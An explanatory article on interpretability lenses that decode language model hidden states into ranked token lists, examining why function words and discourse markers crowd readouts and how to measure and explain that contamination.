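# Function words and discourse markers in the vocabulary decoded from language model representations

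## How a hidden state is turned into a list of words

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. In between, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, have built several tools that translate these numbers into words. The tools take the numbers at one point in the network, score every item in the model's vocabulary against them, and list the items with the highest scores. For a question about how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the list may contain "spider", a word that occurs in neither the question nor the answer. But the lists also tend to fill up with "the", "and", "however" and commas, and it is often unclear whether these mean anything.

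### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model works on tokens, which are the entries of a fixed vocabulary that includes common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks and spaces. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 of them. Its largest version represents each input token as a vector of 1,600 numbers and passes that vector through a stack of 48 layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. Part of the update draws on the vectors at earlier positions in the text, so the vector at "Jordan" can hold information about the "Michael" just before it.

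A hidden state is the vector at one token position after one layer. Because every layer adds to the same running total, researchers call that total the residual stream. They also call a hidden state an activation of the residual stream.

In its last step, the model turns the final hidden state, a vector of 1,600 numbers, into a probability for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. It first normalizes the vector, or rescales it to a standard size, and then multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row of 1,600 numbers for each token. A token's score, called its logit, is the inner product of its row with the normalized state, which is computed by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that sum to one.

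As an invented example, suppose a model has three numbers per state and only four tokens, and the normalized state is (2, 1, −1). The row for "spider" is (1.5, 0, −1), so its score is 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. "The" has the row (1, 1, 0) and scores 3, "web" has (1, 0, −0.5) and scores 2.5, and "however" has (0, 1, 1) and scores 0. Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 62%, 23%, 14% and 1%. "The" ranks second, ahead of "web", only because its row points partly in the same direction as the state.

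### Three lenses

A lens is any method that applies this last step early, to a hidden state from an intermediate layer. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes all lenses in one notation, where a map transforms the hidden state and the model's own unembedding matrix then scores the result. Lenses differ in the map they use. Below, $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$ and $W$ is the unembedding matrix.

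The oldest and simplest is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2020) described in *interpreting GPT*. Apart from the normalization it has no map at all:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

Decoding a hidden state this way shows what the model would predict if the later layers added nothing. On GPT-2, the predictions made surprisingly good sense. When the input had reached "aut" in "an autoregressive language model", some of the earlier layers predicted "oreceptor" before the later ones settled on the correct "oregressive". After "175", the prediction was at one stage "million", where the text had "billion". The method can work because each layer only adds to the existing hidden state, so the middle of the network may use the same coordinates as the end. Nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" as a caveat because they expected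 the hidden states to hold other information that scores over tokens would not reveal.

It doesn't work everywhere. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, got poor results with it on several other model families. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, for instance, the top token in more than half the layers was often just the input token again. They also found that the logit lens systematically gives some vocabulary items more probability than the final layer does. Their replacement, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer:

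$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

Here $A_\ell$ is a square matrix and $b_\ell$ a vector, together an affine map. Training starts with $A_\ell$ as the identity, which leaves the state unchanged, and adjusts the map until the lens's probabilities $q$ come as close as possible to the probabilities $p$ that the model gives at its final layer. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over a large body of text:

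$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over all vocabulary tokens $v$ and is zero only when the two distributions agree. The model stays frozen throughout. The tuned lens therefore gives the best available estimate of the final output from this layer.

A lens that predicts the model's answer well can do so without showing the intermediate steps. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compared lenses on a prompt whose answer was "red" and whose unspoken intermediate step was "Mars". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network onward. It tended to give lower ranks to intermediate steps like "Mars", which a researcher would want to see.

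Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, had built a third lens for this purpose, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Nudge the *j*-th number of a hidden state very slightly, and the entry in row *i* and column *j* gives how much the *i*-th number of the final state moves in response, per unit of nudge. The J-lens averages such tables into one matrix per layer:

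$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

The average covers the prompts in a corpus, the position $t$ of the nudge, and the position $t'$ of the effect, which can be the same position or any later one. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity gives the logit lens. The standard corpus is 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each, though in Gurnee and colleagues' tests, ten prompts were enough to beat the other two lenses. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they measured the effect at the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes brought more noisy tokens into the lists.

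The published code differs slightly from this formula. *REVEAL* (2026), which applies the lens to records of AI agents at work, describes the official estimator as summing over the later positions and averaging only over source positions and contexts. If all sequences are equally long and every pair of positions counts equally, the two versions differ only by a constant factor. The normalization cancels this factor, so the word lists are the same.

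The J-lens lists words that a hidden state makes the model more likely to output, now or later, across contexts in general. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) contrasts this with what one particular context happens to elicit, and averaging over prompts is meant to remove that context-specific part. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), also says that a listed word is one the model could produce if asked, not necessarily one it is about to write.

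*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the token "Jordan", the model already retrieves facts about the man, including "basketball", but a lens that looks only one token ahead may well miss "basketball" because it is a poor guess for the very next word. The review also explains why a tuned lens and a J-lens differ even though both are linear approximations. The tuned lens is fitted by regression, so it captures what usually ends up in the final layer when "basketball" is present at the current layer, including everything later layers tend to compute from it. The J-lens uses the Jacobian, which measures the effect of an infinitesimally small change, too small to set off that further processing.

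Gurnee and colleagues tested the logit lens, the tuned lens and their J-lens on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept. The J-lens recovered the most concepts on every set, though its margin over the logit lens was modest on two of them. These tests favor the J-lens because they measure what it was designed to do. The tuned lens best matches the model's actual next-token distribution because it is trained to do so. The J-lens matches it worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network.

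*J-Space* (2026), a small public replication posted as a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compared the logit lens and the J-lens on Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the logit lens gave "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to 24.

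The logit lens needs no data, but the other two methods must be estimated from a set of texts. Each estimation is called a fit. A refit repeats the estimation with different texts, a different random seed or a different sample size, and may give different words.

### Ranking, scoring one token, and sparse decomposition

The usual way to use a lens is to sort the whole vocabulary by score and look at the top five or ten entries. This ranked list is the readout. The formulas above contain two steps that sound as though they might reshuffle it, softmax and normalization, and for the J-lens *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) shows that neither does. Softmax preserves order. The common form of normalization multiplies each entry of the vector by a fixed gain and divides the whole vector by a single positive number $r$, which is the same for every token. Write $\Gamma$ for the gains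 and $w_v$ for the row of token $v$, and the score becomes

$$\text{score}(v) = \frac{1}{r}\,\langle d_v, h_\ell\rangle, \qquad d_v = J_\ell^{\top}\,\Gamma\, w_v$$

Every token therefore has a fixed direction $d_v$ at each layer, and its rank depends on the inner product between that direction and the hidden state. For example, "the" ranks high in a readout when the hidden state has a large inner product with the direction for "the", whatever the reason.

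A researcher who already has a word in mind can skip the ranking and compute only that word's inner product, or the cosine similarity, which ignores the lengths of the two vectors. Gurnee and colleagues do this to test whether a specific concept is present above some threshold. Common words can't crowd out others because there is no list, but the researcher can only find concepts they thought to look for.

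The third method, sparse decomposition, tries to rebuild the hidden state out of a few token directions:

$$h_\ell \approx \sum_{v} c_v\, d_v, \qquad c_v \ge 0, \quad \text{at most } k \text{ of the } c_v \text{ above zero}$$

The limit $k$ is needed because there are far more tokens than there are numbers in a hidden state, so without it the same state could be written as a sum of token directions in endlessly many ways. Gurnee and colleagues typically allow no more than 25 tokens and choose them with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that adds tokens step by step and adjusts their weights as it goes. The resulting list is usually less repetitive than a ranking. If "spider" is already in the sum, adding "spiders" explains little more, whereas both would sit near the top of a ranking. The list is also a very partial description, since the token directions found this way never accounted for more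 than a tenth of the variation in the hidden states.

All three methods can describe a hidden state only with single tokens. In a J-lens readout, "prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and in one of Gurnee and colleagues' test scenarios, blackmail appears as "black". At some positions and layers, Gurnee and colleagues could not make sense of the top tokens, and they do not know whether the cause is noise, missing vocabulary or their own failure to recognize the content.

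### Reading a direction instead of a state

A lens can decode any vector of the right length, even one that doesn't come from a particular text. One example is a steering vector, which researchers add to the hidden states to change a model's behaviour, for instance to make it more formal. Other examples come from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a small number of recurring directions, called features, each of which needs a label. Decoding a steering vector or a feature takes little compute and gives a first idea of what it stands for.

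Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, did this with the "Assistant Axis", the direction that separates a model's ordinary helpful-assistant state from states in which it plays some other character. They extracted the axis from Qwen3-32B separately in 31 languages and read each version with the J-lens, by ranking and by sparse decomposition. In 26 languages, the first token selected by the decomposition was "recommendations" or "policies". They found the rankings noisier. The logit lens returned nothing interpretable in any language.

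### Function words, discourse markers and content words

Linguists distinguish content words, which carry the subject matter, from function words, which mainly do grammatical work. Content words include nouns ("spider"), main verbs ("spin"), adjectives ("venomous") and many adverbs. Function words include articles ("the", "a"), prepositions ("of", "in"), conjunctions ("and", "or"), pronouns ("it", "they") and auxiliaries ("is", "would"). *Non-Zipfian Distribution of Stopwords or Function Words and Subset Selection Models* (2026) describes function words as a closed class that does not change over time, and contrasts them with the words in a book's index. Discourse markers, such as "however", "so", "actually" and "but", link or frame whole statements. They overlap with function words, since "but" is also a conjunction.

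The same paper concedes that the classification of individual words is always open to debate. "Will" is an auxiliary in "she will go" and a noun in "he left a will". "Like" can be a preposition, a verb or a filler, and "well" can be a discourse marker, an adverb or a noun. In running text, the sentence shows which use is meant, but a readout gives only the token. As He and colleagues point out with the example of "bug", every sense of a token shares one row of the unembedding matrix. The score for "bug" alone therefore does not separate insects from software faults, and the score for "well" does not separate its uses either.

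Ready-made lists of common words don't settle it either. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) prints the list used in its experiments, which is the default English list from the website Ranks NL. It includes "so" and "but", but not "like", "well" or "however". It also omits "will", although it includes "would", "won't" and "he'll".

A generic token is a function word, discourse marker, punctuation mark or space that appears in readouts whatever the text is about. Contamination occurs when generic tokens take up places in a readout without providing information about the particular hidden state. For example, "however" is contamination if it would have appeared anyway, but not if the hidden state pushes the model towards a contrast.

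### What a mixed list looks like

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a short paragraph about the logit lens, pooled the final-layer states into one vector for the whole text, and decoded it. The top six tokens were "the", a comma, "a", a quotation mark, "in" and "that". These tokens don't reveal the topic, but the vector did contain it. After Wu and colleagues filtered out the part of the vector that mostly carries frequent tokens, the top six included "activations" and "representations". A pooled vector differs from a hidden state in the middle of the network, so this example doesn't show how bad contamination usually is.

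The J-lens ranking that Yoo and colleagues print for the Tamil version of the Assistant Axis is more typical and harder to judge. It lists "support", "either", "available", "areas", "or", "include" and "items". "Support" fits a helpful assistant. "Either" and "or" are function words. "Include" and "items" are content words by any definition, but they are almost as uninformative. The sparse decomposition of the same direction begins with "recommendations" and contains neither "either" nor "or", but this method can also return uninformative tokens. Its first few for the English axis include a bracket with a colon and a line break.

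A reader can't tell from the list alone whether a common word is noise or part of what the direction represents, because in both cases the word simply appears with a high score. Leaving out "either" and "or" would be right if they appear for any direction one decodes. But an assistant often lays out alternatives, so a direction that represents being an assistant could quite possibly make those two words more likely for that reason. The Gemma example has the same ambiguity. "Been", "not" and "a" look like noise next to "spider", but each is a grammatical next word after "the animal that spins webs has".

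## Measuring how much of a readout is generic

Readouts from a few dozen unrelated texts can show how often words such as "either" and "or" appear regardless of topic. Counting these words before filtering makes sense because a filtered list no longer shows how many there were.

### Five measurements

Suppose a researcher reads the top $k$ tokens for each of $n$ unrelated prompts. The simplest measurement is the share of these $nk$ places that go to words on a stop list, which is a fixed list of common words. If $R_i$ is the readout for prompt $i$ and $S$ is the stop list, then

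$$\text{stop-list share} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |R_i \cap S|$$

The share depends on the word list used. The Ranks NL list mentioned above contains "so" but not "however". A list of function words also misses "include" and "items", the two nearly empty words in the Tamil readout. Nor does the share distinguish an "or" that appears everywhere from an "or" that this hidden state specifically promotes.

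Frequency rank needs no stop list. The researcher sorts the vocabulary by how often each token occurs in a large corpus, gives the most common token rank 1, and reports the median rank of the tokens in the readouts. This catches words like "include". But rare tokens aren't always informative. For the prompt about Mars in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the logit lens returned fragments in the earlier layers, such as "vah" and "valea", that are rare but meaningless. The choice of corpus can also distort the ranks. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) used a lowercase collection of books, in which "The" has a count of zero even though models often predict it.

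A third measurement is the number of different tokens that rank first (distinct top-1 tokens) across the unrelated prompts. If 60 prompts produce only a handful, the lens's output probably depends little on its input. The count ignores everything below first place, though, and a lens that returned random tokens would still score high.

Recurrence looks at one token at a time. It is the fraction of unrelated prompts that have token $v$ somewhere in their top $k$:

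$$f_k(v) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : v \in R_i\}$$

Checking which tokens recur across prompts finds generic tokens without a predefined list, including any that are specific to one lens. Gurnee and colleagues noticed some in their "template lens", a variant that builds a direction for each of about 12,700 common words from passages leading up to that word. A small set of words ranked near the top for a high fraction of transcripts where they seemed irrelevant. The prompts have to be unrelated, because if they are all questions, a recurring token may reflect their being questions.

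Some recurrence is also normal in a model's ordinary next-token predictions. Nielsen and colleagues measured it in five models, using 50,000 snippets of 20 words from each of three corpora. The most recurrent token was in the top ten for between 11,715 and 19,255 snippets, or 23% to 39%. It was usually a line break, a comma, "the", "and" or "in". So if "the" appears in 30% of a lens's readouts, the lens may just be reproducing the recurrence in the model's own predictions.

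The last measurement is the correlation, for one hidden state, between the scores of all tokens in the vocabulary and the logarithms of their corpus counts. It detects a general tilt towards common tokens, but it covers some 50,000 scores and the reader sees only the top ten, so the visible list could change completely with little effect on the correlation. The result also depends on which corpus supplies the counts. For the model Pythia on a mixed collection of texts, Nielsen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between how often the most recurrent tokens recurred and how frequent they were in the same collection. With frequencies from the books, the correlation was 0.25.

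All five numbers should be reported layer by layer, because the mix of common and rare tokens changes with depth.

### Choosing a baseline

In an invented example, a researcher reads the top ten tokens for each of 50 unrelated prompts, and function words take 210 of the 500 places, or 42%. Whether that share is high depends on what it is compared with.

One option is to compare the readout with ordinary text. In *The Psychological Functions of Function Words*, Chung and Pennebaker (2007) report that English has fewer than 400 function words, which make up over half of the words in daily speech. In their archive of 67 million words, the 50 most common words accounted for 41.8% of the text, with 35% in published writing and 48% in speech. *Vocabulary* reports that the 100 most common words in the spoken part of the British National Corpus, most of them function words, account for 58.6% of it.

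Another possible baseline is the share of function words in the vocabulary itself. Chung and Pennebaker estimate that an English speaker knows well over 100,000 words, so 400 function words would be under 0.4% of them. (The chapter prints 0.04%, which doesn't fit its own counts.) The share is larger in a model's vocabulary, because "the" and "The" are separate tokens, and so are the versions with a space in front. If each of the 400 words had four such forms, they would fill 1,600 of GPT-2's 50,257 entries, or about 3.2%. The models in *Silent Dissent* (2026) have larger vocabularies, with between 128,256 and 262,144 entries.

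| Baseline | Expected share | Observed 42%, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 100 commonest words in British speech | 58.6% | 0.7 times |
| 50 commonest words in mixed English text | 41.8% | equal |
| 1,600 entries in GPT-2's vocabulary | 3.2% | 13 times |
| 1,600 entries in a vocabulary of 262,144 | 0.6% | 69 times |

A readout made up of 42% function words is unremarkable compared with ordinary text but far above the share in the vocabulary. Ordinary text is the fairer baseline for a lens that should predict the next token, such as the tuned lens. The comparison is still rough, because text has one word at each position and the readout has ten. The vocabulary baseline tests whether a lens prefers function words to tokens drawn at random, and almost any lens will, because the model learned from text full of them.

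The model's own top-ten predictions are a closer match than either. Nielsen and colleagues call a token a hub if it is in the top ten for at least 100 of their 50,000 snippets. For Pythia on the mixed collection, 540 hubs appeared an average of 598 times each, filling about 65% of all top-ten places. For the other models and corpora, the share is 65% to 83%. Not every hub is a function word, but 42% no longer looks high compared with these shares.

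Belrose and colleagues also use the model's output as the baseline, in a measure they call bias. They average a lens's probabilities over a dataset, do the same for the model's final layer, and compute the KL divergence between the two averages. For the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of a small Pythia model and one about 75 times larger differ by only 0.0068 bits. Bias shows whether a lens gives some tokens more probability on average than the model does, but not whether the lens's output depends on the text, because a lens that always returned the model's average distribution would have a bias of zero.

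Unlike these baselines, decoding random vectors shows what the lens returns when there is nothing to find. Belrose and colleagues scored decoded lists by how similar in meaning their tokens were. For one set of weight vectors from a small model, the tuned lens's lists scored 0.124 and the logit lens's 0.075. On random matrices the scores were 0.116 and 0.070, so nearly all of the difference between the lenses was there without any real content to decode.

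### A test of the J-lens on GPT-2

A self-described beginner, who used AI to write the code, tested the J-lens on GPT-2 and published the results. The implementation passed two basic checks. It gave exactly the logit lens's output when the identity matrix replaced $J_\ell$, and its derivatives matched the effects of directly nudging the network to within one part in a million.

The main test used 60 prompts that were not used to fit the lens. For each one, the author took GPT-2 small's top prediction for the next token and looked up its rank in both lenses at 11 layers, with 0 as the best possible rank. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers. Its median rank was in the thousands in the early layers and only came down to between 5 and 38 in the last two, while the logit lens's median rank stayed between 1 and 43 throughout.

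That fit used only 30 sequences of text. A refit on 150 gave similar results, with median ranks of 11,184, 12,717, 9,493, 3,596, 4,351, 1,756, 2,035, 457 and 405 over the first nine layers. Leaving out the opening positions of each sequence during fitting helped far more. With 16 positions left out, the average rank in the early layers fell from 8,320 to 1,937, and with 32 it fell to 408, but the J-lens still did worse at every layer. Gurnee and colleagues tried something similar on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and saw no meaningful improvement, so leaving out these positions may matter more for small models.

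The J-lens's poor result on this test is consistent with the original paper, where it also came last at matching the model's next-token predictions. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as "a feature rather than a defect".

A second test, whose result is harder to explain away, measured how much probability each lens gave to the next five tokens when reading from layer 9. The J-lens should pick up words that come later, but it did worse at every distance, by 8 to 9 nats. A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a gap of 8 nats means the probability was about 3,000 times smaller.

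On GPT-2 medium, the J-lens did worse at 22 of 23 layers and nearly tied at the other, with ranks of 220 and 221. The gap on future tokens was smaller than before, but it grew from 5.0 nats for the nearest token to 7.3 for the fifth. If the J-lens were better at predicting further ahead, the gap should have shrunk for later tokens.

The author then followed up on a commenter's claim, made in response to the J-lens's announcement, that token frequency inflates the readouts. GPT-2's final normalization adds a fixed vector to every state, and the unembedding matrix turns this vector into a fixed bias for each token, positive or negative, regardless of the text. The commenter had found a correlation of about 0.67 between this bias and log token frequency. The author got r = 0.656, using frequencies from a sample of 300,000 tokens.

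Both lenses end with the same normalization and unembedding, so both contain the same bias. At the lowest layer, subtracting it moved the right token's rank from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. A random ordering of GPT-2's vocabulary would put the right token at about 25,000 on average, so without the bias the J-lens did worse than chance. Its original rank of 2,759 came from the bias toward common tokens. The same layer had a rank of 11,184 in the 150-sequence fit, so the individual numbers are rough. The bias doesn't explain why the J-lens did worse than the logit lens, because it still did worse at all 11 layers after the subtraction.

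According to the commenter, subtracting the bias also moves the readouts towards rarer and more specific tokens. The resulting tokens were rarer than the median token on GPT-2 small, but not on GPT-2 large.

One version of the J-lens, which kept only the largest 1% of the entries in $J_\ell$ and set the rest to zero, did appear to beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But its top five tokens were all filler, such as commas and spaces, and only nine different tokens ranked first across all 60 prompts. The entries that were kept traced back to two of the three dimensions in which GPT-2's hidden states take extremely large values. Keeping the largest entries preserved these outliers and discarded most of what depended on the text.

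These results are weak evidence about how the J-lens performs on current models. GPT-2 small and medium are old and have only 124 and 355 million parameters. The logit lens is also unusually strong on GPT-2, as Belrose and colleagues note, which leaves the J-lens less to correct. The fits used far fewer texts than the standard 1,000, but this is a weaker reason to discount the results, since ten were enough on Claude. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written by an outside researcher who ran tests on the much larger Qwen 3.6 27B, favors the J-lens over the logit lens for practical use.

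### Why rank-based accuracy favors common tokens

The sparsified lens could win by listing filler because common tokens are so often the correct next token. In British speech, the 100 most common words make up 58.6% of the text, so a lens that ignored the hidden state and always listed the vocabulary in order of frequency would have the correct next word in its top 100 more than half the time. Its median rank would be below 100, far better than the J-lens's in GPT-2's early layers, even though its output would contain no information about any hidden state.

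The GPT-2 test used the model's own first choice as the target, which makes the problem worse. In the study by Nielsen and colleagues, Pythia's first choice on the mixed collection was correct 39% of the time when it was a hub, 28% when it wasn't, and 37% overall, which implies that about four in five of its first choices were hubs. Predicting common tokens is a sensible strategy for a model, so a lens can score well by predicting them too.

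Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens's matrix does almost nothing in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. Its whole advantage over the logit lens there comes from the vector $b_\ell$, which is the same for every text. The tuned lens is still the best predictor of the model's output at those layers, even though this advantage doesn't depend on the input.

To keep common tokens from scoring well, a test needs a different target, such as the unspoken intermediate concepts that Gurnee and colleagues looked for. Their measure, pass@k, is the fraction of these concepts that reach the top $k$ tokens at any layer. In two of their six sets of prompts, the next token was a period or a line break, and the tuned lens recovered almost none of the concepts because it correctly predicted that token instead.

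*Silent Dissent* adds a control. It checks how often a lens has the intermediate entity it is looking for in the top 100 tokens, then subtracts how often an unrelated control entity appears there:

$$\text{score} = \text{hit@100}(\text{target}) - \text{hit@100}(\text{control})$$

A lens that returns only commas and "the" scores zero because it hits neither the target nor the control. A lens that lists names indiscriminately also scores zero, because it hits the control as often as the target.

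## Why common words receive high scores

A language model has to give common words high probabilities because they so often come next. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* shows where training leads a 2026 test model with one adjustable bias per token. Raising the bias for "the" improves the prediction wherever "the" comes next and worsens it everywhere else. The two effects balance only when the average probability of "the" equals its share of the training text, so training can settle only where

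$$\bar p_v = f_v$$

Here $\bar p_v$ is the model's probability for token $v$, averaged over all training contexts, and $f_v$ is the token's frequency.

Many models have no such bias, but their average predictions can still come close to the word frequencies in their training data. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) compared the two for GPT-2 and found a KL divergence of only 0.14 for all four sizes of the model. The model must therefore encode word frequency somewhere, and a lens that reuses that part will tend to list common words.

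### Word frequency in the prediction head

All three lenses end with the prediction head (the final normalization and the unembedding matrix), so a bias toward common words there affects all of them.

Kobayashi and colleagues studied the fixed vector that GPT-2's normalization adds to every state. Removing it from GPT-2 small flattened the average predictions and raised their divergence from the corpus frequencies from 0.14 to 0.83. In the two largest sizes, the divergence rose only to 0.17. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts human-written text, rose from 19.4 to 65.9 in the smallest model but only from 11.4 to 12.1 in the largest, so the larger models must store most of their frequency information elsewhere. The common form of normalization described earlier has no such vector.

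Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, found frequency information in the rows of the unembedding matrix. They averaged each token's probability over 8,192 text samples and tried to predict the logarithm of this average, $\log \bar p_v$, from the token's row $w_v$:

$$\log \bar p_v \approx a\cdot w_v + c$$

The direction $a$ and the constant $c$ are the same for every token. This formula explained 86% to 89% of the variation in GPT-2, GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B and GPT-J. To test whether the direction has a causal role, Cho and colleagues shifted the rows of selected tokens along it, aiming to raise or lower the tokens' average probabilities by factors of up to 20. The resulting probabilities missed their targets by an average factor of about 1.2 in GPT-2 small and 1.9 in GPT-2 XL.

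A single vector or direction is too simple an explanation for newer models. Wu and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to the unembedding matrices of versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, which splits each matrix into separate channels. Each channel turns one direction in the hidden state into a pattern of scores over the vocabulary, with a strength given by its singular value.

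Wu and colleagues then built an artificial hidden state, the "average token", whose scores match the logarithms of the word frequencies as closely as the matrix allows:

$$\hat h = W^{+}\log f$$

The matrix $W^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the unembedding matrix, which maps scores back to a hidden state. Removing one channel's direction at a time from $\hat h$ changed the scores of the 100 most frequent tokens most when the channel had one of the largest or smallest singular values. In the Qwen model, the scores of rare and randomly chosen tokens depended much less on these channels.

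The weak end is easy to overlook because its channels contribute little to the scores of a typical state. But when Wu and colleagues tested filtered vectors from Qwen on tasks such as search and clustering, removing the weak end raised the average task score from 50.1 to 53.2, while removing the strong end lowered it to 47.5. A correction aimed only at the strongest direction could therefore miss much of the problem.

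The average token is computed from the matrix and a table of word counts, not from a real text. It therefore shows where the matrix can express word frequency, but not how much frequency information a given hidden state contains. The pooled text vector described earlier, whose decoded list lost its function words after filtering, is better evidence of that amount.

*Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) finds a similar pattern inside the network. It decodes directions from the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every position separately, in models trained on different collections of text. The contrast between common and rare tokens dominated the decoded lists for every collection, and no other pattern recurred across all four collections of natural text. This contrast dominated even for control texts without natural word order, though the underlying connections were much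 weaker. Word counts alone therefore seem enough to produce a direction that separates common tokens from rare ones.

### A component that all hidden states share

Hidden states from unrelated texts have a lot in common. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the vectors models compute for texts lie in a narrow cone instead of pointing in all directions, which means that their average is far from zero. Let $m$ be the average hidden state at one layer, taken over many texts. Any hidden state $h$ is then $m$ plus a deviation, $h-m$, and the score of a token splits the same way:

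$$w\cdot h = w\cdot m + w\cdot(h-m)$$

For the logit lens, $w$ is the token's row of the unembedding matrix, including the gains from the normalization. For the J-lens, it is the token's direction $d_v$. The formula leaves out the normalization's divisor, which is the same for every token and so doesn't affect the ranking.

The shared part, $w\cdot m$, is the same for every text. Only the second part depends on the particular hidden state. In this invented example, a researcher decodes one state from a text about volcanoes and one from a text about music:

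| Text | Token | Shared part | Part specific to this state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volcanoes | "the" | 6.0 | 0.1 | 6.1 |
| Volcanoes | "volcano" | 1.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Music | "the" | 6.0 | −0.2 | 5.8 |
| Music | "violin" | 1.0 | 4.3 | 5.3 |

"The" ranks first for both states, although the first barely raises its score and the second slightly lowers it. The volcano state raises "volcano" by 4.0 and "the" by only 0.1, but "volcano" would need an increase of more than 5.1 to rank first. A researcher who sees only the final scores would conclude that both states are mostly about "the".

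At the final layer, the shared part has an exact meaning. A token's log-probability is its score minus a quantity that is the same for all tokens. Averaging over contexts gives

$$w_v\cdot m = \mathbb{E}[\log p_v] + C$$

where $m$ is now the average of the final states after normalization and $C$ is the same for every token. The shared part is therefore the token's average log-probability, up to a constant. A gap of 5.0 between "the" and "volcano" means that "the" is typically about 150 times as probable, since $e^5 \approx 148$.

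Cho and colleagues also start from this identity when they derive their frequency direction from the mean final state. They replace the average of the log-probabilities with the logarithm of the average probability. This approximation is less accurate for a word like "volcano", which is very likely in a few texts and very unlikely in the rest. Its average log-probability is lower than its overall frequency would suggest, so the shared part disadvantages topical words more than their rarity alone would.

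Whether the mean state at earlier layers favors common words has to be tested, because the mathematics doesn't guarantee it. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) decodes the mean state of an unusual model with only one layer. The ten highest-ranked tokens were frequent function words and punctuation, including a comma, "and", "the" and "in". None of these ten appeared in the top ten when the mean input embedding was decoded the same way, so the preference didn't just carry over from the input.

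The same paper tested whether the model would stop using the shared component if it had another place to store word frequencies. Adding an adjustable bias to the output of a small version of the model shortened the mean vector by only 6%, from 64.5 to 60.3. The bias decoded to the same ten tokens, so the model stored the information in both places. The shared component may have remained because it also serves another purpose, such as keeping the length of the state stable for the normalization.

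But a shared component doesn't have to carry word frequency in every model. Kobayashi and colleagues studied BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. They found that just before the head added its fixed vector, the states were almost at right angles to that vector. They concluded that this preference for common words enters only in the head.

The logit lens decodes the shared component unchanged. The tuned lens can change it with the vector $b_\ell$, but because this lens is trained to match the model's output, it tends to replace the shared component with something close to the average output, which also favors common words.

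The J-lens has no such vector. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* derives the best linear approximation to the final state, with a constant term included. If $\bar y$ is the average final state and $S$ is the best-fitting matrix, the two approximations are

$$\text{best fit: } \bar y + S(h-m), \qquad \text{J-lens: } J_\ell m + J_\ell(h-m)$$

The matrices $S$ and $J_\ell$ are equal if the hidden states follow a normal distribution, but the constant terms can differ even then. The best fit maps the average hidden state $m$ to the average final state, while the J-lens maps it to $J_\ell m$, which need not resemble anything the model outputs. $J_\ell m$ might decode to "the" and "and", or to a few odd tokens that then appear in every readout. This last point is an inference from the formulas, but it is easy to check by decoding $J_\ell m$ for a given lens.

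### The loss used to fit the tuned lens

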